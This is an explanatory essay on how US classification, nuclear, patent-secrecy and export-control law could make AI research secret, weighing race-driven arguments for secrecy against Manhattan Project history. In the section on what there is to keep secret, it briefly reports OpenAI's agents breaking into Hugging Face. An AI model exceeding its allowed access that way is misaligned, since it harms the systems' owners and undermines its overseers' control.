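# Secrecy and Classification of AI Research as a Consequence of Treating AI as a Security Matter

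## How does a government make knowledge secret, and why might it do so with AI?

Governments keep some scientific and technical knowledge secret because a hostile state or group could use it. In the United States the main instruments are a presidential order on classified information, a statute on nuclear data, another on patents, and export rules. Their drafters mostly had weapons and military technology in mind. In June 2026 the US government applied one of these instruments to commercial artificial intelligence (AI), and officials, companies and researchers now disagree about how much further it should go. How far it goes will affect whether people who study the dangers of AI can still do their work, whether the public can judge what companies and agencies are doing, and whether rival states could ever check each other's promises about the technology.

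Suppose a researcher finds a way to train a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) for a third of the usual cost, and she wants to publish it. Her method would save a foreign military as much money as it would save universities and start-ups. Whether the US government can stop her depends less on how dangerous the method is than on who pays her, what she has signed, whether she files for a patent and who is present when she explains it.

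### Why a threat invites secrecy

The political scientists Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver described a process they called securitization. A leader presents an issue as a threat to survival, an audience accepts the claim, and exceptional measures that would normally meet resistance come to seem justified. The term applies whether or not the threat is real. Secrecy tends to follow because the threat usually involves an enemy. Once officials say an enemy could use a technology against the country, any fact about it becomes something the enemy might want, and discussing its weaknesses openly looks like helping an attacker. Secrecy also makes the original claim harder to dispute, because people cannot see the evidence for it.

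US policy on AI has moved partly in this direction. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a shift from AI safety, such as giving systems human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattack. The order behind that shift, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of June 2026, refers to "new national security considerations" and says the government will confront threats to the country. This is a fairly mild form of securitization, because the order also aims to promote the industry. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, though it does require a classified process for measuring models' cyberattack capabilities. Ten days after the order's release, the Commerce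 Department went much further and barred foreign nationals from two commercial models without a licence, in a letter that did not explain why.

### Ordinary classification

Classification is a government's formal decision that only people it has cleared may see a piece of information. The US rules stand in the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), better known as Executive Order 13526. Four conditions must hold:

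- The person deciding has "original classification authority". The President, the Vice President and agency heads have it, along with officials who receive it by designation or written delegation.
- The government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
- The information belongs to one of eight categories, which include scientific and technological matters relating to national security and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems.
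- The official can reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The expected damage sets the level: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

The second condition matters most for the researcher. An official can classify her method under this order if the Defense Department paid her to develop it, but not if she funded the work herself or did it for a company with no government contract, because then the method is not the government's. A grantee who believes that her own finding needs classifying may also have to protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. The order forbids officials to classify basic research "not clearly related to the national security", but this would probably not protect her work, since the White House already treats frontier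 models as a security matter.

Officials face other limits on paper. They may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. They must normally set a release date within 10 years, or within 25 if the information is sensitive enough. If they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they must leave the information unclassified, but that rule gives nobody a right they can enforce in court.

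To see secret information, a person needs both a clearance and a "need to know". A clearance is an official finding that the government can trust the person with information up to a certain level. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes the strict wartime form of need to know, under which people received only the information their jobs required. Organizing a project this way is called compartmentalization.

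Classification then extends to new documents that repeat the secret information, through what is called derivative classification. Suppose an agency has classified the researcher's method, and a colleague in a government laboratory summarizes the method on one page of a report about a model trained with it. He needs no classification authority to mark that page. He carries the marking over from his source, and if he used several sources, he applies the longest period of secrecy among them. Nobody has to reassess whether releasing the page would do harm. Officials may also classify a collection of individually unclassified items if the collection reveals something that the items do not. They could conceivably apply that rule to AI test results, since fifty unremarkable findings might together reveal a model's weaknesses.

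### Information that is born secret

Nuclear information is classified differently. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data for information about nuclear weapons and nuclear material. Quist explains that anything that fits the definition is Restricted Data from the moment it is created, without an official having to decide so, and that the government's only power is to release it. This applies even to information the government doesn't own, so a private person without a clearance could work out something that fits the definition and have no right to possess it. Although the Act does not forbid her to have the idea, she may not communicate it to anyone without authorization. Regulations from 1998 soften this a little by requiring the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary to determine personally, in writing, that privately generated information is Restricted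 Data. The first such determination, in 2001, concerned a laser process for separating isotopes.

By contrast, Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, call ordinary secrets "born in the open" because someone must act to make them secret. The researcher's training method contains no nuclear data, so the Act does not cover it, but it might cover some AI models. Zhang and Henderson argue that if the public could retrieve nuclear weapons information from a model's openly released weights (the numbers that a trained model consists of), the weights might be born secret. If a company kept the weights private and filtered the model's answers, the Act might cover only the outputs. This argument relies on analogy with older cases. If it holds, a company could accidentally create a state secret in a training run, and the people best able to tell the company so would not be allowed to discuss the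 secret.

### The tools that reach private research

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order an invention kept secret when a private researcher applies for a patent, even if the government had no part in the work. The Patent Office's notice in the Federal Register (2025) sets out the procedure. If the head of an interested agency finds that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order. The Patent Office then neither publishes the application nor grants the patent. An order lasts up to a year, and the agency can keep renewing it. The inventor may petition to have it lifted, but the Patent Office forwards the petition to a defence agency, which decides it. The Patent Office expects about five such petitions a year.

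That is very few compared with the 6,471 orders in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Agencies obtained 356 new orders that year, compared with 45 in fiscal 2020. None of the 356 was a "John Doe" order, the kind imposed on private inventors, although there had been 25 of those the year before. Outsiders cannot tell how many orders concern AI, if any. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) noted that the government had not released the criteria it was then using. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) had suggested that John Doe orders might be open to constitutional challenge as prior restraint, meaning a government order that forbids publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards, but it knew of nobody who had gone to court. A researcher can more easily avoid an order by posting her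 paper without filing for a patent, because the order attaches to a patent application.

Export controls depend on who receives a technology. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, a section of the Commerce Department's export rules, results that researchers intend to publish fall outside the controls, so a researcher can share them with anyone. If her employer intends to keep a method private, she loses that protection, and explaining the method to a foreign colleague in California may be a deemed export. US rules treat such a release as an export to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Lawful residents of the United States do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

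Whether an export needs a licence usually depends on a published control list. A rule would have added model weights to that list, but the Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025. The department can also require a licence by writing confidentially to a single company, as it did to the AI company Anthropic on June 12, 2026. The letter required a licence before any export, "including deemed export", of the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which quotes a copy seen by Bloomberg. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order also covered the company's foreign employees in the United States. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a second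 letter on June 26 exempted them and certain trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5.

The legal basis was new and possibly weak. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asked what the export was: the weights, the act of answering a prompt, or the capability. The Harvard Law Review essay finds it a considerable stretch to call an answered prompt a "release" of the model, since the user never sees weights or source code. The government would likely reply that rivals can train their own models on a model's answers, so access gives away part of the technology. The essay finds this unpersuasive, because the export rules exempt compiled software from deemed-export controls even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it. A letter that named the researcher's unpublished training method would probably avoid this difficulty, because explaining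 the method to a colleague transfers the technology itself.

Contract terms draw less attention and may well stop more papers. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tells its staff that they lose the fundamental research exclusion from export controls if they accept either a requirement that a sponsor or the government approve publication or limits on the research team's citizenship. A contract clause could therefore bring a researcher's work back under export controls even if a university office signed it two years before she had the idea. If she has ever held a clearance, she may also have to submit writing that touches on secret work to an agency before publication, a process called prepublication review. Executive Order 13526 provides a procedure for people with authorized access to challenge a classification without retribution, but it doesn't cover documents under prepublication review.

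### The policy of 1985 and where it stops

The main protection for open science is a directive that President Reagan signed on September 21, 1985, after a dispute over unclassified papers at scientific conferences. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189, defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production. Its central commitment is that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted".

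When national security requires control over research, the directive names classification as the mechanism. Agencies must decide whether to classify research before they award a grant or contract. They may not restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified, federally funded fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". The policy is intended to keep work either secret, with the formal safeguards of classification, or open, without officials creating categories in between. The Defense Department later reaffirmed the policy in a memorandum that the Association of American Universities published as *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

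NSDD-189 covers less than its reputation suggests. Its exception for statutes allows restrictions under export law, invention secrecy and the Atomic Energy Act. Agencies must also review ongoing projects periodically for possible classification, which Physics Today called a loophole, so research that began in the open can later become secret. Because the directive is a presidential policy, a later president can withdraw it. The biggest gap for AI is in the directive's definition of the research it covers, which clearly includes a university researcher's work on a federal grant but excludes work at a company that trains frontier models and keeps its methods to itself. Much of the research on cheaper training takes place at such companies.

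### What there is to keep secret

"Secret AI research" can refer to at least five different things, and the harm done by keeping them secret varies widely. The case for protection is easiest to make for model weights, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Outsiders then can't examine the model in full, though a developer can let them test it without giving them a copy. Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make a model cheaper to train or more capable, are harder to keep, since another team may find the same method independently. Hiding them slows everyone who would have built on them, including people trying to work out why a model behaves as it does.

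Test results that detail how a model helps attackers may themselves help attackers, but customers and legislators have little else to judge a model by. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the small federal centre that tests AI models had stopped publishing its research. Incident reports, like aviation accident reports, are valuable because other people read them. When OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into the technology company Hugging Face, other developers learned of a failure they might otherwise have had to discover for themselves.

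Secrecy about government rules is the hardest to defend, because developers can hardly follow rules they have not seen. The June order called for a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government early access to their models. The White House announced that the framework had met its August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, starting with which models it covered. There is a case for hiding an exact testing threshold, since a developer who knew it could build a model to land just below it, but this does not explain why the rest of the framework should be secret.

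### Company secrets and state secrets

Most secrecy in AI today is commercial. Companies withhold methods to stay ahead of competitors, and enforce this through employment contracts and trade-secret law. The state helps them by prosecuting theft. Mint's *AI national security threat* describes the conviction in January of a former Google engineer for stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, and the arrest in October of an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. Cases like these give officials a reason to treat company secrets as national ones, but prosecuting the theft of a trade secret does not turn it into a state secret.

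If a researcher works at a frontier company, her employer will probably block her paper long before any government official hears of it. But the company can later decide to publish the method, show it to an outside safety group under a confidentiality agreement, or trade it to a partner. If an agency classifies the method under a government contract, the agency makes those decisions, and the company can't explain the method even to its own engineers unless they have clearances and a need to know.

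## Who wants AI research kept secret by the state, and what is their case?

Some people want the US government to take over these decisions from companies so that the United States builds much more capable AI before China does. Others want governments to restrict dangerous research so that nobody builds such AI soon. Both groups think models and methods spread too easily now, but they would treat the researcher's cheaper training method differently.

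### Secrecy to win a race

The current debate goes back to 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He thought that by about 2027 companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human experts at most intellectual work. He wanted the government to help secure the labs before then, protecting both model weights and algorithmic secrets. He thought weights would matter most once AGI existed, and that stealing GPT-4, an OpenAI model of the time, would do China little good. But he argued that algorithmic secrets needed protection immediately, because companies were already working out the methods AGI would depend on, and an employee could reveal one in a short conversation.

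His measures amount to compartmentalization and military security. Researchers would hold clearances and work in rooms built for classified material, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave their jobs. Data centres would have no connection to outside networks, and the National Security Agency or a similar body would continually test their security by trying to break in. He thought only dozens of people at a company needed the details of any one breakthrough. He expected little change for most university scientists, because he believed nearly all frontier progress happened inside companies that had already stopped publishing it. The state would add the power to vet employees intensively and threaten leakers with prison.

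Aschenbrenner accepts that all this would slow companies down, but argues that a country is better off working at 90 per cent of its former speed and keeping its discoveries than working at full speed and losing everything to spies. He wants the government to impose the delay on all companies because no single company will accept it while its competitors don't.

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, described what a government-backed project might look like, after interviewing more than 100 specialists for their firm, Gladstone AI. They would move research, including work on algorithms, to guarded sites far from cities. Employees would be vetted on where they have travelled and where their relatives live, and would hand over their personal phones for review. Harris and Harris would also not publish training methods. They argued that American companies shouldn't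 "return the favor" after DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released techniques that made its training far more efficient.

Some of this secrecy would also keep information from the American public. Harris and Harris list freedom-of-information requests and local government records among the ways that details of a site could leak. They want the government to know more than it does now, through direct contact with company researchers and whistleblowers. But most of the specialists they consulted doubted that the government could run such a project well from day to day, so Harris and Harris propose a partnership with companies.

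Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a narrower case for secrecy in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They want states to protect the weights of the most advanced models from terrorists and small pariah states. Between great powers, they rely on deterrence, with each side threatening to sabotage any project that might let the other dominate. A state can only deter a project it knows about, and their measures for keeping the arrangement stable include "transparency into datacenters". A government that followed this advice would keep its model weights secret but let rivals learn something about its datacenters.

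### Secrecy to stop one

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, think that if anyone built AI far beyond human ability using anything like current methods, it would probably kill everyone. In 2018 MIRI began keeping much of its research unpublished by default, partly because it feared speeding up the field. In 2025 its researchers drafted a treaty that would restrict research that makes such AI easier to build.

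Aschenbrenner would let a security-cleared American team use a cheaper training method and keep it from China. MIRI's researchers would prefer that nobody developed it, because cheaper training makes it harder to hold AI back by limiting access to computer chips. They would therefore regard even a well-guarded national project as a threat.

### The argument and its weak points

The best case for state secrecy combines points from several of these writers:

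1. A rival who steals a model or the method behind it gets cheaply what cost the leader years of work, and the lead disappears.
2. The leader needs that lead, because it gives time to make powerful AI safe before competition forces a rush.
3. Criminals and terrorists can also use what researchers publish or fail to guard.
4. A government can release a secret later, but it can't recall a publication.

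**Theft.** The first claim is close to self-evident for weights. Harris and Harris add that the victim can end up behind, since the thief also has its own discoveries and its unspent budget. They concede in a footnote that a country with more chips could get better results from the same stolen model. Theft would therefore erase a lead in training the model but not a lead in computing power.

It is much less clear how often such thefts happen. In 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced charges against the Google engineer whose later conviction was mentioned above. According to the indictment, which Aschenbrenner quotes, the engineer pasted material from Google's files into a note-taking program and uploaded it as PDFs without immediate detection. This is good evidence that a determined employee could take trade secrets from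 a large company, but the evidence about weights is thinner. Harris and Harris say that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier company, but they rely largely on unnamed sources. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that China is stealing weights now, but cites no evidence there. A successful theft might leave no public trace, so the lack of proof doesn't show that the companies are secure, but it leaves outsiders largely unable to check how big the problem is.

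**Rediscovery.** A rival can also discover a method on its own, so a secret's value depends on how long that takes. Aschenbrenner estimates that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2. At that rate, a country whose methods are two years ahead of its rival's needs about 10 times less computing power for the same result, and one four years ahead needs about 100 times less. This fits his claim that good security could be worth 10 to 100 times more computing power. On the same trend, a method that cuts the computing power needed for training to a third is equivalent to about a year of ordinary progress.

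Aschenbrenner expects American companies to be years ahead if they can keep their secrets. If rivals instead found equivalent methods within four months, their advantage would shrink to a factor of about 1.5. That is less than the threefold increase in China's computing costs that he loosely attributes to US export controls on chips.

Four months is a realistic figure for at least one important method. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, without publishing how it had trained it. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which scored similarly on many tests, and published its weights and a paper describing the training. DeepSeek may have started work before it saw o1, and outsiders can't rule out that it learned something from OpenAI's models or staff. But o1 had already shown that the approach worked, and OpenAI could hardly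 have hidden that while selling the product. Harris and Harris themselves cite DeepSeek's models as evidence of significant independent Chinese progress.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a rougher measure of how fast capability spreads. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that they trailed the best models by about three months on average, compared with roughly a year in its 2024 estimate. Newer models may have changed the gap again. The gap reflects computing budgets and companies' release decisions as well as the spread of methods, so it doesn't show how long any particular secret would last. Even so, these figures suggest that secrecy about training methods usually delays others by months. A method that depends on years of costly experiments might stay secret for longer.

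**Time for safety.** Extra months could still be valuable. Aschenbrenner imagines that a leader who is a year or two ahead could take an extra six months for safety research at the critical point, which a leader only one or two months ahead could not do. But this assumes that the leader would pause. Aschenbrenner himself complains that companies put commercial interests first whenever security requires a hard choice, and Harris and Harris say that competition leads companies to cut corners on controlling their models. A government project would be under less commercial pressure, but its managers would still fear China. If China's work were also secret, they could not know how large their lead was and would probably assume it was small.

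Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that a state that expects to lose the race may attack the leading project before it finishes, so a large lead might bring sabotage instead of time for safety work. In their view, that time would have to come from rivals restraining each other.

The danger from terrorists and criminal groups is a strong reason to protect model weights. A group that steals a model can remove its safeguards and run it, even if it could not train one itself. The same reasoning applies to a working method for getting around a model's safeguards. It applies much less to a cheaper way of training frontier models, since few criminals have the thousands of chips needed to use it. Publishing it would mainly benefit companies, universities and states. A US secrecy rule would also leave foreign companies free to publish open-weight models, which criminals can download.

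**Irreversibility.** Publication can't be undone, but a secret finding can still be published later, so waiting is valuable when nobody is sure how dangerous a finding is. This is the most general of the four points and probably the hardest to dismiss. Aschenbrenner supports it with a wartime precedent, in which the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed to withhold his measurements of graphite. But the point applies to every finding, including harmless ones, so an official can't use it to decide which to withhold. Delay can also do permanent harm, for instance if a company releases a model with a flaw that another team has found but isn't allowed to describe. An official would have to compare the likely damage from publishing with that from waiting, and the answer will often differ between a model's weights and a paper about them.

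The case for secrecy is therefore much stronger for weights than for methods, and it depends on how the leader uses the time secrecy gives it. Someone who accepts the whole case could reasonably want much tighter security at a few companies without wanting the government to control what the rest of the field publishes.

### What the US government has adopted

The US government has taken up some of these ideas without locking down the companies. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which mainly aims to get the best commercial models into military and intelligence agencies faster. It also gave agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect their technology. The agencies may help companies to vet staff, share intelligence about threats, secure data centres and stop distillation attacks,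 in which someone trains a model on another model's answers. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, read the memorandum and the June executive order as a turn towards a more cautious, "custodial" policy.

The memorandum's public text doesn't require companies to get security clearances for their researchers, move them to guarded sites or stop publishing. But Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, by September 3, and told agencies to write standard methods for testing AI "at appropriate classification levels". People without clearances can't know what the annex contains, so the government may have decided more than the public text shows.

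In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, using the term he had told the government to adopt in place of "artificial intelligence." CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, would lead it alongside the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Clayton's office oversees the US intelligence agencies, so putting him in charge fits the shift from AI safety to AI security, although the Force must also consult consumers, religious organizations and public interest groups.

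The Force adopted its charter on October 15. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that members will review AI risks and how companies report hacks, breaches and other incidents, then recommend improvements that agencies can make under existing powers. Officials told the Journal that industry would remain the main means of managing risk. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that the charter proposes examining whether the law should require companies to report breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such a requirement would give the government more information, but the public would benefit only if someone published it.

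Clayton told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would help the country deal with AI's other risks. This is close to Aschenbrenner's argument about the value of a lead, but it doesn't include his commitment to use part of that lead for safety research.

At its first meeting, the Force commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The Force has 120 days to report to Trump. Counted from October 15, the deadline is February 12, 2027, though the charter allows an extension.

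### The bugging case

Two days before that meeting, prosecutors unsealed their complaint against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder. According to the complaint, staff found the device wrapped in toilet paper behind a television on September 30. In a later court memorandum, described in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, prosecutors said he had exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family who urged him to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. They also said he had booked a one-way flight to Riyadh. He has not stood trial.

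Officials immediately presented the case as a matter of national security. Clayton said it showed why the Force was so important, according to government statements in The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*. The charge is narrower. Prosecutors accuse Alfozan of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, and have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, as the Associated Press reported in The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026).

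On November 24 a magistrate judge ruled that Alfozan could leave jail on a $1 million bond. His lawyer said in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as a Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. Prosecutors replied that the defence had no grounds to assume their investigation was complete. If the allegation is true, it supports Aschenbrenner's warning that spies can collect methods from conversation. It would also show that a company caught a spy with its own staff and cameras, then called the FBI, without the research being classified.

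### Whether AI research is born secret anywhere

The United States has not publicly enacted a born-secret rule for AI research. The June memorandum's public text contains none, and the Force has announced none. Some other governments might not publish such a rule if they had one, and a legislator or ministry somewhere may have drafted one. Aschenbrenner's plan could work without such a rule, because it controls people through their clearances and jobs. But a researcher who had never joined the project, and whose work fell outside the patent and export rules, could work out the same method and post it online. To stop her, Congress would probably have to pass a law for AI like the one it passed for nuclear weapons in 1946.

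## What did secrecy do for and to the Manhattan Project?

For about six years before Congress passed that law, American physicists and then the US Army kept atomic research secret through voluntary agreement, employment rules and wartime powers. Supporters of AI secrecy take a favourite example from this period, the graphite measurement that Fermi agreed to withhold, and critics take several of their own. The Manhattan Project, the army-run programme that built the first atomic bombs, was about as good a setting for secrecy as any government is likely to get, because the country was at war and the government paid for nearly all the work.

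### What the physicists withheld

The secrecy began with scientists. After learning in January 1939 that uranium atoms could be split, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard took his worries to colleagues at Columbia University, as Physics Today (1976) recounts. He thought each splitting atom might release enough neutrons to split others, and that Germany might use this to build a bomb. He asked physicists in several countries not to publish on the subject. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, says the campaign had modest success. Szilard persuaded American, British and Danish scientists but not Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose team published in March and April 1939. A week after the second paper, German officials held a secret meeting on fission and started a project in the war office.

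Szilard would have struggled to keep chain reactions secret even if Joliot had agreed. Fermi, Joliot and J. Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of learning about fission, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022).

Szilard had more success in 1940. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many of them, and the practical candidates were graphite and heavy water. In April, Fermi and a colleague at Columbia measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and got a low figure, which meant that graphite should work. Szilard wanted the figure kept secret. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague sided with Szilard, and the paper went unpublished. In June the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to review papers on fission before publication. According to Quist,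 authors would circulate sensitive results to a few colleagues and publish later under the original date, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery.

In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite from the Siemens company, found that it absorbed too many neutrons and concluded that carbon was unsuitable. The German programme turned to heavy water, never got enough of it and never built a working reactor. In the usual account, Bothe made a mistake that Fermi's unpublished paper would have corrected, so withholding it may have kept Germany from building the bomb.

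Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the German reports and found that Bothe was largely right about the graphite he had. Physicists on both sides measured how far neutrons travelled through a block and calculated absorption from that distance, using an assumed value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. Everyone assumed too low a value, so everyone's absorption figures came out roughly a fifth too high. Correcting the error doesn't rescue the German material:

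| Graphite | Absorption as measured in wartime (millibarns) | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens, tested by Bothe | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| AGX, an ordinary American grade | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Speer, from unusually pure Pennsylvania coke | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| AGOT, made for the first reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | – | 3.2 |

A German theorist had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8, which put Siemens graphite right at the limit. The problem was boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons and which furnaces couldn't remove. Bothe wrongly blamed the carbon itself, but another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron about three months later. By February 1942 the German army knew of the impurity and judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. The Americans succeeded because a Pennsylvania company had found exceptionally pure petroleum coke, and because the government could commandeer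 a manufacturer to turn it into graphite. Germany was severely short of all kinds of coke, and its supply of American petroleum coke had ended in January 1940, before Fermi made his measurement.

The Germans would therefore have learned from Fermi's paper that their graphite was impure, which Hanle told them anyway. A promising American result could still have led them to look for purer coke in 1940, when their army was more patient, and nobody can rule out that they would have found some. But Ord mentions another problem with the usual story. Soviet physicists worked out how well graphite moderates neutrons and published the result in 1940 in the American journal *Physical Review*, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. Secrecy about graphite probably delayed Germany by a few months at most, and perhaps not at all.

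Louis Turner at Princeton withheld the other famous paper from that year, which suggested making the element now called plutonium for use in bombs. According to Ord, American scientists worked out in May 1940 that plutonium should be usable in a bomb, and German scientists had the same idea in July.

Secrecy also helped reveal the project, because Soviet physicists noticed that prominent American physicists had stopped publishing in journals and inferred that the United States was working on a bomb.

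Wartime secrecy may still have worked against Germany. German spies appear to have learned little about the American programme. The most important secret was probably that a bomb could be built within a few years, because governments hesitated to spend enormous sums on something that might prove impossible. The Soviet Union expanded its effort when it learned in 1942 that others were working on a bomb, and again after Hiroshima proved that one worked. If Germany had known how seriously the Americans took the idea, its army might not have handed the work to a civilian ministry in 1942. That is a better argument for secrecy than the graphite story, although it is also a guess about what German officials would have done.

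### Compartments

Quist traces compartmentalization to a civilian research committee under Vannevar Bush in 1940, whose members wanted to convince the armed services that professors could keep secrets. General Leslie Groves, who became famous for the practice, took charge of the project in September 1942. He enforced it more strictly and across a much larger organization, which employed about 125,000 people at its peak. His staff cut up blueprints so that nobody could see a whole plant and split orders for raw materials among suppliers to hide their purpose. Groves also thought ignorance kept scientists productive, and he testified in 1954 that if he told the project's leaders everything, "they would just be frittering from one thing to another."

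Quist quotes Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, who said in 1950 that a project like this needed enough secrecy to "avoid interference" with its command. Such secrecy protected Groves from Congress and other officials as well as from Germany.

Secrecy delayed the project, most clearly before Groves arrived. In 1941 British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible and sent their report to Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee. Briggs put it away without showing it to his own scientists. They learned of its findings only after Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to ask why nobody had replied. The British had also realized that a uranium bomb would need fast neutrons, a point the American programme had missed for two years.

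Szilard, who had pressed for secrecy in 1939, told senators in December 1945 that compartmentalization had caused this failure. Without it, he said, the United States would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. His own dates don't quite support that claim. He thought Americans should have reached the British conclusion in the autumn of 1940, about nine months before they learned of it in mid-1941. If the first test had come nine months before July 1945, it would have taken place in the autumn of 1944, several months after the Normandy landings. Szilard had also quarrelled with the Army for years. But nine months is a long delay in a war, and Quist likewise thinks that secretiveness by Briggs, and by Breit about fast neutrons, probably held the programme back significantly.

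Uranium enrichment provides a later example. The Navy had a pilot plant that concentrated the useful form of uranium by thermal diffusion. Groves knew about it in December 1942, but the Manhattan Project didn't take up the method until mid-1944. According to Szilard, at least two scientists broke the rules to tell Oppenheimer's laboratory about the Navy's results, and Oppenheimer's staff then officially requested information they already had. Thermal diffusion could not enrich uranium all the way to bomb grade, but it was efficient as a first stage feeding the other plants. An Army representative told senators that the resulting plant had shortened the war by a week. Rivalry between the services may explain part of the delay, since the Army showed little interest in the Navy's work, but secrecy left few people able to object.

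Oppenheimer won the main exception. He ran Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, and persuaded Groves to let its scientists talk to one another across groups. Those with the right badge could attend a weekly colloquium on the problems of the whole laboratory. In return they accepted a fence, censored mail and restrictions on travel. Open discussion suited the work, because designing the plutonium bomb required nuclear physicists, mathematicians and explosives experts to solve one another's problems. The ordinary rules still applied outside Los Alamos, including at the plants that enriched the uranium.

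### The uranium at Oak Ridge

The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, carried out the last stage of uranium enrichment. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, recounts in his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985) that Emilio Segrè, a senior colleague, visited Oak Ridge and saw workers moving a large container of uranium dissolved in water. Segrè asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way, and they saw no reason not to.

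As Feynman tells it, Army officers thought the plant was safe because they knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never have that much in one place. They didn't know that water slows neutrons down, which makes them far more likely to split uranium atoms. A chain reaction in a wet solution can therefore start with a small fraction of the amount a bomb requires. The radiation could have killed the people in the room, though the reaction would not have levelled the town. The workers storing the material couldn't recognize the danger because they weren't allowed to know what they were making or how it behaved.

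Los Alamos scientists calculated how much uranium could safely be kept together, and Feynman went to Oak Ridge to explain the limits. Oppenheimer had told him that if officers objected, he should say Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless its staff understood the problem. The officers quickly relented. Feynman then taught the staff how neutrons behave, and engineers changed the plant's design.

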